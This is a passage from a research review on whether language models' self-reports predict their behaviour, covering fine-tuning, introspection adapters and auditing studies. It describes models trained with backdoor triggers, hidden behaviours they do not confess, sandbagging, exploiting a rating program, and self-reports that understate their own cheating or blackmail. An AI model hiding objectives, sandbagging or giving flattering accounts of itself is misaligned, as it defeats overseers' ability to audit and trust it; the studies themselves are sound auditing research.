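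The average correlation between self-report and human rating was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. People agreed more about which models were guarded than about any other quality, yet models' own ratings of guardedness correlated with theirs at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but with 25 models that is still compatible with no relation. Self-reported verbosity also hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

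Because the human ratings were noisy, even perfect self-reports could have correlated with them at only about 0.55 to 0.78. The average correlation of 0.09 is far below that limit. A better objection is that most of the items concern general tendencies, while the replies came from only 20 particular requests. By the correspondence principle, one would expect weak correlations from this mismatch.

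*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reduces the mismatch between questionnaire and scenarios by building the scenarios from the questionnaire statements. It compares 25 models on four traits and finds that self-reports often fail to rank the models correctly. A model could reasonably endorse a general principle and still make exceptions, such as favouring the other person's point of view except where that would do harm. The study therefore checks the models' choices against those of human respondents, and stark inconsistencies remain. Asking models for a specific rate does not solve the problem either. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Blandfort and Pawar had models predict how often they would do various things in described situations, and the predictions correlated with measured behaviour at 0.04 overall and 0.03 for sycophancy.

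Part of the trouble may be that differences in questionnaire scores often have little to do with the traits in question. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 models, one item per conversation. About half of its statements are reversed, so that an anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 5, one model averages 4 on the first kind of statement and 2 on the second. Its estimated trait score is

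3 + (4 − 2)/2 = 4

and its response bias, the tendency to pick high numbers whatever the statement, is

(4 + 2)/2 − 3 = 0

Another model averages 4 on both kinds of statement, so its trait score is 3, which is neutral, and its bias is 1. Without reversed statements, the questionnaire would give both models the same anxiety score.

Response bias accounted for 9 to 16% of the variation in answers among nearly 21,000 people, depending on the trait, and 81 to 90% among the models. The 10 commercial models generally showed less of it than the open ones, but they still showed some. Meyer and colleagues conclude that a model's apparent profile can change with the choice of items. A self-report that mostly reflects response bias is unlikely to predict behaviour, even if the model could answer better in another format.

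The correlation between self-report and behaviour may also depend on who rates the behaviour. When Contreras replaced the human raters with three language models, the correlation for responsiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.53, though human and model ratings agreed fairly well (0.59). Controlling for the length and formatting of the replies did not remove the correlation. The evidence for a difference between human and model raters is a single test that only just reached significance. If the difference is real, models may share an idea of a good assistant that shapes both how they describe themselves and how they grade one another. Researchers who used only model judges could then mistake the effect of that shared idea for accurate self-report.

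Existing models are not ideal for this comparison because they differ in many ways that outsiders cannot see, and researchers have to estimate each tendency from noisy samples before they can check whether the model reported it correctly. Fine-tuning lets researchers choose which tendency to train into a model.

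## Self-reports of tendencies put in by fine-tuning

When researchers fine-tune a tendency into a model, they know what an accurate self-report would be. They choose training examples that show the behaviour but never describe it, so the model cannot repeat a description it has read. They then ask about the behaviour in a new conversation and compare the answers with those the model gave before fine-tuning. They can also train two copies of a model in opposite directions, which should produce opposite reports, a variation that repeated runs of a single model lack.

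### Risk and insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Tell me about yourself*. They fine-tuned models to always pick the riskier of two options, without labelling either as risky. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts that another model, fine-tuned on programs with security holes, could state, "The code I write is insecure".

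In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated these tests on open models. They asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and had the model rate the security of its code from 0 to 100. After fine-tuning across all layers, 100% of Gemma 2 9B's answers about risk matched its training, as did 82% of Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B's answers about code. In a third task, they trained Gemma 2 27B to play a game in which it must get the user to say a secret word without saying it first. When they asked which word it wanted the user to say, 72% of answers were right when the word was "ring" and 68% when it was "spring".

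Questions about risk or code security have only two broad answers, though. Anything in the fine-tuning that made the word "risk" more likely would produce a correct report, even if the model had no information about its own choices.

### Randomly assigned preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for reports that a model could hardly get right by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices made by 100 characters. Each character chose between two versions of one kind of thing, such as flats for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor, and the versions differed on five attributes. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. The character picks the option with the higher total

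w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where each w is a weight and each x is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled to a common range. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for ceiling height and 20 for natural light, and two flats differ only on these. Flat A has values of 0.9 and 0.3, so it scores −72 + 6 = −66. Flat B has 0.2 and 0.6 and scores −16 + 12 = −4, so Macbeth takes flat B. The training examples contained the choice but never the weights.

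Plunkett and colleagues measured what the models had learned by giving them new choices and using logistic regression to calculate which weights best explained their answers. These learned weights correlated with the assigned ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, they told each model to imagine making the choice as that character but to state only how heavily it weighed each attribute. The stated weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini.

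Random weights prevent a model from reporting its preferences accurately just by guessing from popular taste. A model knows from pretraining that most people like high ceilings, so it could correctly report a preference for them without any information about its own choices. When the weights are random, Macbeth is as likely to prefer low ceilings, and such a guess will get the direction right only half the time. Some of the model's original taste might survive fine-tuning and affect its choices, which would give a guesser a small advantage. To measure this advantage, Plunkett and colleagues asked the models the same questions before fine-tuning. The models' answers correlated with the learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

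A correlation of 0.54 is still modest, no higher than the average when people retake an implicit measure a month or two later.

A second round of fine-tuning improved the reports. The researchers trained the models on correct statements of the weights for 50 characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two groups. The correlation rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o mini, close to the roughly 0.80 that is the highest figure Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights. The training also improved reports about 100 new characters whose preferences had not been put in by fine-tuning, with the correlation rising from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini.

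The result for new characters is harder to interpret because their weights were not randomly assigned. The models had to use general knowledge to choose for these characters, and could have used the same knowledge to answer the questions. The extra training may have taught them to express common sense as numbers on the right scale.

### One direction for conduct and talk

Fine-tuning often works through an adapter, a small set of additional weights that leaves the original ones unchanged. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the layer with an adapter computes

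h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

where B and A are narrow matrices, r is their rank and α sets the strength. With a rank of 1, B is a single column b and A a single row a, so the added term is α(a·x)b. The input determines how much the adapter adds, but the direction is always b. For a matrix of 4,000 by 10,000, such an adapter has 14,000 numbers instead of 40 million.

Bozoukov and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter on one layer produced nearly as many correct reports as a much larger one. They then replaced the adapter with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the model's activations. They either extracted this vector from the adapter's effects or trained it directly on the examples.

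| Correct reports | Risk | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapter, all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-1 adapter, one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Vector extracted from the rank-1 adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had already examined what such adapters do in Gemma 3 12B. An adapter for risky or safe choices added nearly the same vector, apart from its sign and size, to a training example and to a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The words that the vector for safe choices made more likely included "cautious", words for "reduce" in several languages, and "clarinet". Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had a representation of caution from pretraining, which it used for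 many purposes, and that fine-tuning pushed the activations towards it.

On this account, the same push makes the model choose the safe option and say "safety" when asked what it prefers, so the model needs no record of its own choices. Fine-tuning also doesn't seem to switch on a general capacity for self-description. When Bozoukov and colleagues applied the risk vectors to questions about code, only 18 to 22% of answers reported insecure code. When they applied the code vectors to questions about risk, 10 to 11% of answers were correct.

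Betley and colleagues acknowledged that the reports might come from a form of introspection or from "a common cause (two different effects of the same training data)", a passage quoted in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. That essay defines *causal bypassing* as an intervention making a model's report accurate without the state it describes causing the report. For instance, a stored sentence such as "I am risk-seeking" would be out of date if the model's choices later changed.

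A shared direction is better than that, because if the same vector drives both the choices and the reports, removing it should change both, so the report depends on a cause of the behaviour. The report could still mislead in other ways. A model whose activations are pushed towards risk might also describe its user, or people in general, as risk-seeking, and its self-report would then carry little information about the model in particular.

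One fixed direction cannot explain the results of Plunkett and colleagues. It would shift every character's preferences in the same way, whereas the model needs 500 different weights to report accurately, including five for Macbeth and another five for Thor. But the model could be retrieving stored facts about the characters that it does not use when choosing. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) say in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the study has strong controls against the model inferring the weights from the prompt, but that the reports may still reflect stored self-knowledge. Plunkett and colleagues accept this possibility.

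### Reports that arrive after the behaviour

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on open Qwen3 models, whose internal workings they could examine. Models of all sizes learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report the new preferences. Early in a further training run with this model, its choices already fitted the assigned weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After three times as much training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although none of the training examples involved reporting preferences.

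Learning a behaviour is therefore not enough to make a model report it. Atkinson and colleagues think the location of the preferences matters. When they removed the adapter one layer at a time, the late version's choices and reports depended on layers five or six places earlier than the early version's did. They also found that a 14-billion-weight model failed to report its preferences when they trained all 40 of its layers, but gave markedly more accurate reports when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Their explanation is that the parts of the model that put information into words operate at a certain depth, so preferences stored in later layers can affect a choice but come too late to be reported.

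The researchers then measured how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. The cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions averaged 0.34 among 32 models with accurate reports, compared with 0.08 among 32 that chose well but reported badly. This counts against pure causal bypassing, in which the two tasks would have no reason to share parts. However, the researchers built all the accurate models on the late version and all the inaccurate ones on the early version, so some of the difference could come from the starting points instead of from accuracy.

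Self-reports can also change faster than behaviour. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Such narrow training can make a model harmful in general, which is called emergent misalignment. They then fine-tuned the models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect. At each stage, they scored the models' replies for harmfulness and asked the models to rate themselves on scales such as good to evil.

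Across 15 models, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. But after the models trained on trivia were repaired, their average self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The full-sized model recovered almost completely, so most of the remaining harm came from the two smaller ones. The harmfulness score uses the worst of ten replies, so it is stricter than the self-rating, but both were close to zero before any fine-tuning. A developer who asked one of the small models whether the repair had worked would have received too favourable an answer.

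### Behaviour behind a trigger

These tendencies appear whenever the subject comes up. A backdoor, by contrast, is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as a rare string of characters. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma to take risks when a trigger was present and to play it safe otherwise. The fine-tuned model chose correctly on nearly 100% of new examples, but it did worse than the model before fine-tuning on questions about whether it had a backdoor.

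A single steering vector could also produce this conditional behaviour, even though the researchers added it to every prompt. They have preliminary evidence that the vector works through attention, which transformers use to bring in information from earlier tokens. The vector seems to make the last token pick up a signal from the trigger, if there is one. That would explain the failed reports, because a question in a new conversation contains no trigger, and without that signal the model's activations would be those of a model that plays safe.

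This is one task on one model, and Betley and colleagues had obtained better results on it, so the failure is not universal. Studies also define success differently. Betley and colleagues showed a model the triggered behaviour and asked for a prompt that would cause it, then checked whether the model's prompt contained the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) sets the harder task of naming the exact trigger when it is absent from the context.

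### Five banned ingredients

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at describing what it has learned. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B write recipes for 900 dishes, then replaced garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar with substitutes. He fine-tuned the model on the edited recipes, which never mentioned a ban. For 100 new dishes, the share of ingredient lists that avoided all five rose from 4% to about 90%. He also asked the model to list what it would use for each dish, then name anything a traditional chef would use but it would avoid. In the second part, the model named an average of 0.16 of the five banned ingredients, down from 0.48 before fine-tuning.

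The untrained model had no ban to report and scored 0.48 by naming common ingredients that it would in fact have used, so the drop to 0.16 is not a loss of self-knowledge. Five is an unrealistic maximum, since few dishes traditionally contain all five ingredients, but 0.16 is still very low for a model that had just learned to leave those ingredients out.

Agarwal also asked which ingredients a professional chef would typically use in each dish, and the answers help explain this result. Before fine-tuning, the model named at least one banned ingredient for 93% of dishes, and afterwards for only 36%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded leaving out the five ingredients lowered this to 14%, and lowered the number of banned ingredients the model said it avoided to 0.07. Fine-tuning had made the model less likely to write the ingredients' names at all, even when describing someone else's cooking,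 so it was also less likely to write "I avoid garlic". Adding 20 examples of the model listing its banned ingredients to the training data left the score at 0.16.

The idea that a single direction affects both what a model does and what it says is consistent with this failure as well as the successes. Fine-tuning on risky choices makes the word "risk" more likely, and that happens to be the right answer when the model is asked about its preferences. Fine-tuning on recipes without garlic makes the word "garlic" less likely, even though the right answer contains it. In both cases, the training may have changed what the model tends to write without giving it any information about itself.

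Agarwal concludes that the model still had access to its constraints, because it did well on another kind of self-report. Asked "what ingredients would you personally use?", the model predicted which of the five would be absent from its recipes with 87.8% accuracy. Always giving the more common outcome for each ingredient would score 77.4%. However, the prompt used to measure avoidance also asked which ingredients the model would include if it cooked the dish. The two requests are almost the same, so the answer to the second is better described as another sample of the behaviour than as a test of whether the model can report it.

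The 87.8% may not describe the fine-tuned model. Only 19% of the recipes used for this comparison left out garlic, but a model that avoids all five ingredients in 90% of dishes must avoid garlic in at least 90%. The recipes therefore seem to come from a model that was not following the ban, perhaps the model before fine-tuning. If so, the comparison is not evidence about whether a model can report a constraint learned in fine-tuning.

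### Introspection adapters

Because untrained reports are unreliable, several groups have trained models to give better ones. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1, after being fine-tuned to admit its factual mistakes, also tended to confess hidden objectives. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues built a tool that auditors can attach to many fine-tuned models.

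They fine-tuned several hundred versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour. For example, one mentioned tidal pools in any context, and another introduced errors when asked to fix spelling. For each version, they wrote a first-person description of its behaviour to serve as the correct answer to general questions, such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics.

They then trained a single adapter, A, on all the versions together. Each training step attaches A to a few of them, asks the questions and changes only A, so as to minimise

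L(A) = −E[log p(y | x, M + Δᵢ + A)]

Here M is the original model, Δᵢ is the change that gave version i its behaviour, x is the question and y is the correct description. The questions are the same for every version, so A cannot succeed by memorising one answer to each question. It has to produce a description based on what Δᵢ changed.

In a final stage, the researchers applied A to versions it had not seen and had a judging model score its reports from 1 to 10. To discourage it from inventing behaviours, they trained A to prefer reports that scored at least 7 over reports that scored at least two points lower.

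The main test used 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and not to confess them. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. One of the ten was right 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 models correctly described their own behaviour at least once. Another model had learned to exploit dozens of flaws in the program that rated its answers. It reported 16 of 52 such behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never stated that their aim was to get high ratings.

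False reports are the main problem. Two of the test models deliberately performed badly to hide their abilities, which is called sandbagging. With the adapter, 33.0% of their responses described some kind of sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of responses from models that did not sandbag. If one audited model in ten were a sandbagger, only about 19% of such responses would come from sandbaggers. An auditor could compare a model's rate with the usual rate instead of trusting single answers, but two sandbaggers are too few to show how well that would work. Shenoy and colleagues also report that when a model has none of the behaviours in the adapter's training set, the adapter tends to make it report them anyway.

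They argue that the adapter brings out information already in an accessible form. In a smaller model, a rank-1 version on a single layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance. They do not claim that the result is introspection. Because the adapter changes the weights, the model giving the report is not quite the model being reported on, and the method may be closer to attaching a measuring instrument than to asking the model.

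### An adapter for each model

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, train a new adapter for each model they audit. Their method, SAR, needs the model's weights and fine-tuning data, but not a collection of other models with known behaviours.

The method first computes a behaviour direction. It runs the fine-tuned model on up to 500 prompts from its training data and the same number of ordinary prompts, records the activations just before the reply begins, and subtracts one average from the other. It also uses a direction that separates describing a behaviour from performing it. To find this direction, Kutsyk and Zieliński wrote 168 pairs of replies with the same content. For instance, one reply might mention a language in plain English and the other might be written in that language.

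The adapter then trains on 37 general questions about the model's behaviour, with openings such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is". The quantity it minimises is

L = L_text + L_behaviour + 10 × L_describe

L_text is the ordinary error in predicting the next token, which keeps the answers fluent. L_behaviour penalises cosine similarity below 0.2 between the activations and the behaviour direction. At 0.05 the penalty is 0.15, and above 0.2 it is zero. L_describe works in the same way for the describing direction. It is needed because the behaviour direction can produce either the behaviour or a description of it. Without L_describe, the model may answer in French instead of reporting that it switches to French.

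Kutsyk and Zieliński compared SAR with an introspection adapter on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. They asked each version 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers was correct.

| | SAR | Introspection adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one correct answer | 66% | 39% |
| Answers that described a false behaviour | 29% | 59% |

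The hit rate is a generous measure because one correct answer is enough for a question to count as a hit. If each answer had a one-in-five chance of being right, 67% of questions would be hits, and an auditor who did not know the behaviour would still have to pick out the correct answer. SAR's advantage in false reports is also less certain than it appears in the table. When independent raters checked the judging model's labels, the introspection adapter gave 1.3 to 1.7 times as many false reports as SAR, rather than twice as many.

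SAR was more consistent, though. On 100% of questions, the introspection adapter identified a model that inserted French phrases into its replies, but it never identified one that switched entirely to French. When Kutsyk and Zieliński taught the first behaviour with a different fine-tuning setup, the adapter's success rate fell from 100% to 10%. An auditor cannot know in advance which of these cases applies, and the adapter still reported a behaviour when it failed. At least 99% of its answers about the model that switched to French described some other behaviour.

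SAR uses the fine-tuning data, so it might be summarising the data without detecting what the model had learned. To check, Kutsyk and Zieliński trained separate SAR adapters at five points while a model was learning to switch to French. The data were the same each time, but the hit rate was at most 8% before the model had properly learned the behaviour and above 50% afterwards. This is good evidence that the reports depend on the model's state, at least for that behaviour.

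SAR can recover a behaviour, such as switching to French, but not the string of characters that triggers it. Reports that described the behaviour correctly often included an invented trigger, such as a user's greeting in Spanish.

These methods work best on tendencies that fine-tuning has recently added, but auditors also want to know about tendencies the model already had. Shenoy and colleagues tested this by training an introspection adapter on a model that already had a hidden behaviour. The model reported the behaviour in 8 to 10% of answers, compared with 22 to 26% when they added the same behaviour after training the adapter. Blandfort and Pawar took a more direct approach and fine-tuned a model on a record of its own behaviour. The model learned to make narrow predictions about itself, but the improvement did not transfer broadly. The training also changed the model's behaviour, so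 the record was no longer accurate.

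## Whether a self-report is about the model that gives it

A model's self-report can be accurate without drawing on any information specific to that model. Suppose a chatbot's self-report includes the statement "I sometimes invent references." This is true of most chatbots, and people have often written about it online, so a model that had learned only how AI assistants usually behave could correctly give the same answer.

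Researchers therefore compare a self-report with an answer that cannot draw on self-knowledge. They can ask a model how often "you" would give in to a user, and then how often a capable AI assistant would. If both answers predict the model's behaviour equally well, asking about "you" adds nothing. They can also give a second model the same information about the first and ask it to predict the first model's behaviour. If the first model still predicts itself better, that is evidence of privileged access. The studies of people predicting their own IAT scores needed similar controls.

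In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova discusses an experiment that lacks such a control. Comsa and Shanahan had a model write a short text and then judge whether its temperature, the setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less common, was high or low. The model was often right, but text written at a high temperature looks odd to any reader. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) adds the control by having models judge sentences from other models as well as their own. According to a survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models predict their own temperature no better than other models'.

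### Predicting one's own next answer

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) reported the first strong evidence of privileged access in *Looking Inward*. They fine-tuned models on 30,000 questions about the models' own answers. One question might contain the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount" and ask for the second letter of what the model would write next. If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Other questions asked whether the model would give an even number or choose the option that made more money. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers compared its prediction with what it wrote in a separate conversation.

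They then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. These are the results on kinds of task that neither model had seen in training:

| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The advantage appears in both directions, so it cannot come from one model being more capable. More data would not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. But in GPT-3.5 the advantage was only 0.8 points.

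Two further results suggest that the models were not just repeating what they had learned in training. The training examples gave only the most likely answer, yet the models also learned how likely it was. For example, if a model names "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% when asked for an animal, it should predict that the second letter of its answer will be "a" with a probability of 70%. Llama's average error on such probabilities fell from 23.0 points to 8.7 when it trained on its own behaviour, but training a model on another's behaviour left the error at 21.3. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%, although it had never trained on questions about the new behaviour.

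Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, internally working out what it would write and then reporting the letter. This would explain why the trained models could not predict the main character of a story they would write, or the length of a reply, since a model cannot work out a long text in a single step of computation. The trained models also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy. Llama predicted whether it would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy.

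### Access or resemblance

Llama might predict its own behaviour well only because no other model resembles it as closely. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tests this explanation by comparing models' stated judgements about language with the probabilities they assign to sentences. The more similar two models' probabilities were, the better one model's judgements matched the other's probabilities. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than this pattern would predict.

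GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, so Binder and colleagues' comparison cannot separate privileged access from resemblance. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, and attributes this to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, but finds no proof that models are explicitly aware of their own processing. The results of *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fit this view. When models were trained to explain a target model's internal workings, the target itself did better than other models, even more capable ones, but accuracy also rose with similarity to the target.

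For behaviour in ordinary conversations, the evidence is against self-reports being specifically about the model that gives them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected behaviours and edited the prompts to find their causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. They then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The training greatly improved the predictions, but Qwen3-8B, when trained on data about Llama 3.1 8B, predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did, and the same was true with the models swapped. Both models are small, so the result might not hold for larger ones.

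*The Quine Test* (2026) makes a similar comparison using written descriptions of a model. When the model and an outside observer were given the same information and prompt, other models could reproduce the model's behaviour equally well from either description.

A model can also seem to have privileged access when the answer is available in the prompt. Ji-An and colleagues derived labels from Llama's activations as it read short descriptions of good and bad acts, and found that Llama could learn to predict the labels from examples. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the input words, before Llama had processed them, and they predicted the labels at least as well as Llama did. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, Llama did little better than always guessing the more common label.

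Another survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. The positive results mostly concern short answers and internal features, in models trained for the task. They do not establish that a model can accurately report how it tends to behave.

### Orderly profiles

Models' answers to personality questionnaires, which ask about general tendencies, can look like those of a person with a settled character. *The Personality Illusion* compares six base models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The fine-tuned models described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, and their answers varied less between runs. Their self-reported traits also correlated much as they do in people. For instance, models that reported more self-control tended to report more conscientiousness and less neuroticism.

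The researchers then gave 12 fine-tuned models tests of risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction found in people, about what chance would give. System prompts describing an agreeable character greatly raised self-reported agreeableness but had little consistent effect on sycophancy.

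The test is demanding in one respect, because a questionnaire could predict a model's behaviour in a way that has no human parallel. It also relies on repeated runs of the same models, which have the limits described earlier. But the result shows that an orderly profile is poor evidence of self-knowledge, because fine-tuning could produce one by teaching every model the same description of a good assistant.

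### Ranking situations

Blandfort and Pawar tested self-knowledge by asking whether a model can predict where it will misbehave more and where less. They used nine evaluations, covering demographic bias, sycophancy, factual knowledge, cheating for points, use of forbidden tools, lying under pressure, blackmail and similar acts, and two aspects of an airline agent's conduct. They tested six small and mid-sized models, and ran three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without reasoning, for a total of 12 entries.

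Each evaluation measures how often the model shows a behaviour under several conditions. The sycophancy evaluation, for example, measures how often the model abandons a correct answer after the user objects, with academic subjects as the conditions. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions, so predictions can score well even if every one of them is too high. Predicting 0% for every subject scores zero.

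| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general and shown the items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

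Seeing the items helped, but asking about "you" did not. The general question did about as well, since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. The 0.35 benefits from averaging several models' answers, which cancels some of their individual errors. In a fairer comparison, which takes one model's answers at a time, the answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models.

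Models given their own records did not show any special insight into themselves either. When models saw their measured rates in some conditions and predicted the rest, the correlation was 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached 0.28. Analysts can differ in skill, so Blandfort and Pawar also had six models read one another's records. On average, the record being a model's own did not improve its predictions.

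Larger models did not clearly do better. On four evaluations that allowed a comparison, frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than smaller models', with an uncertainty range of −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible.

### How much there is to know

The average behaviour of other models is the best predictor in the table, but it is not a standard that a self-report has to beat. Blandfort and Pawar use it to estimate how much of a model's behaviour is specific to that model:

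specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measurements. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 1 − (0.6/0.9)², or about 0.56. Other models' behaviour accounts for 44% of the variation that researchers can measure reliably, and the remaining 56% is specific to this model. Some of that 56% may be impossible for any model to report, so the share is an upper limit on what self-knowledge could add.

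The share was about 0.04 for factual knowledge, because models largely find the same subjects hard. A model that knew itself perfectly would give almost the same answer as one that knew only about AI models in general, so a lack of difference between the two questions is weak evidence about self-knowledge. The share was about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules, because models differ in which customers' demands they give in to. A model with self-knowledge could therefore have done much better than a general answer on this behaviour.

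The airline test is also one of the least precise. It has only seven conditions per model, and even when given the items, the model sees only the start of a long conversation and would have to predict the rest. Demographic bias is a better test because the share is 0.76, there are 33 comparisons per model, and the items contain the whole decision. The question about the model and the one about AI agents in general both scored 0.26 on this test, but measurements for five of the 12 entries were too noisy to include.

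There is weak evidence that self-reports are partly about the model that gives them. After Blandfort and Pawar removed what other models' behaviour could predict, self-reports made with the items still correlated with behaviour at 0.15 for demographic bias and 0.21 for sycophancy. This could be self-knowledge, or the self-reports may reflect something about the items that the average of the other models doesn't capture. In the data used to develop the methods, models also predicted themselves better than they predicted others on factual knowledge and forbidden tools, but this advantage disappeared in the data held back for the final test.

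### A flattering bias

Asking about "you" did change the level of the answers. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models' estimates for themselves were on average 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when they saw the items. For factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, their estimates for themselves were 7 points higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, but the difference is large and has a simple possible explanation. Models may answer "Would you do this?" with a statement of policy, such as "I would not", but answer a question about AI agents with an estimate. In a follow-up with six models, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of the answers about AI agents.

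Explaining the test more fully made the denials stronger. One Gemini model estimated its average rate of cheating for points at 75% when the question described the situation in general terms, but at zero when the question specified that cheating meant picking a wrong answer to get more points.

A developer who cannot test a behaviour directly would therefore do better to ask the model what capable AI agents would do than what it would do itself. The answer will be about as accurate and usually less flattering, but the developer will still learn little about that model in particular.

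### Training on the model's own record

Blandfort and Pawar also measured how much more often each of four models endorsed a behaviour when endorsing it meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". They then fine-tuned each model to predict its own rates of saying "yes". All four became better at predicting the gap between the two endorsement rates on new topics, but the training also changed the gap itself, by an average of 0.05 in Gemma 4 31B and 0.27 in Llama 3.3 70B. A model trained this way can therefore describe how it behaved before the training instead of how it behaves now.

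The published figures support this for Qwen2.5 72B, whose predictions correlated at 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour. They do not support it for Llama, Blandfort and Pawar's main example, whose predictions correlated at 0.74 with its old behaviour and 0.93 with its new behaviour. Llama's behaviour changed the most, but its predictions seem to have changed with it, as GPT-4o's did in Binder and colleagues' experiment.

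Behaviour can also become easier to predict for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. After training, Gemma's self-reports of demographic bias improved by 0.41. But the training had also made Gemma more typical, so the average of other models became a better predictor of Gemma too, by 0.12. At most 0.29 of the improvement is therefore specific to Gemma, and the improvement did not extend to factual knowledge or sycophancy.

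### Why some self-reports succeed

These results may only seem to conflict with the experiments in which models correctly reported preferences that fine-tuning had given them, because naming an implanted trait, predicting a single answer and ranking situations are different tasks.

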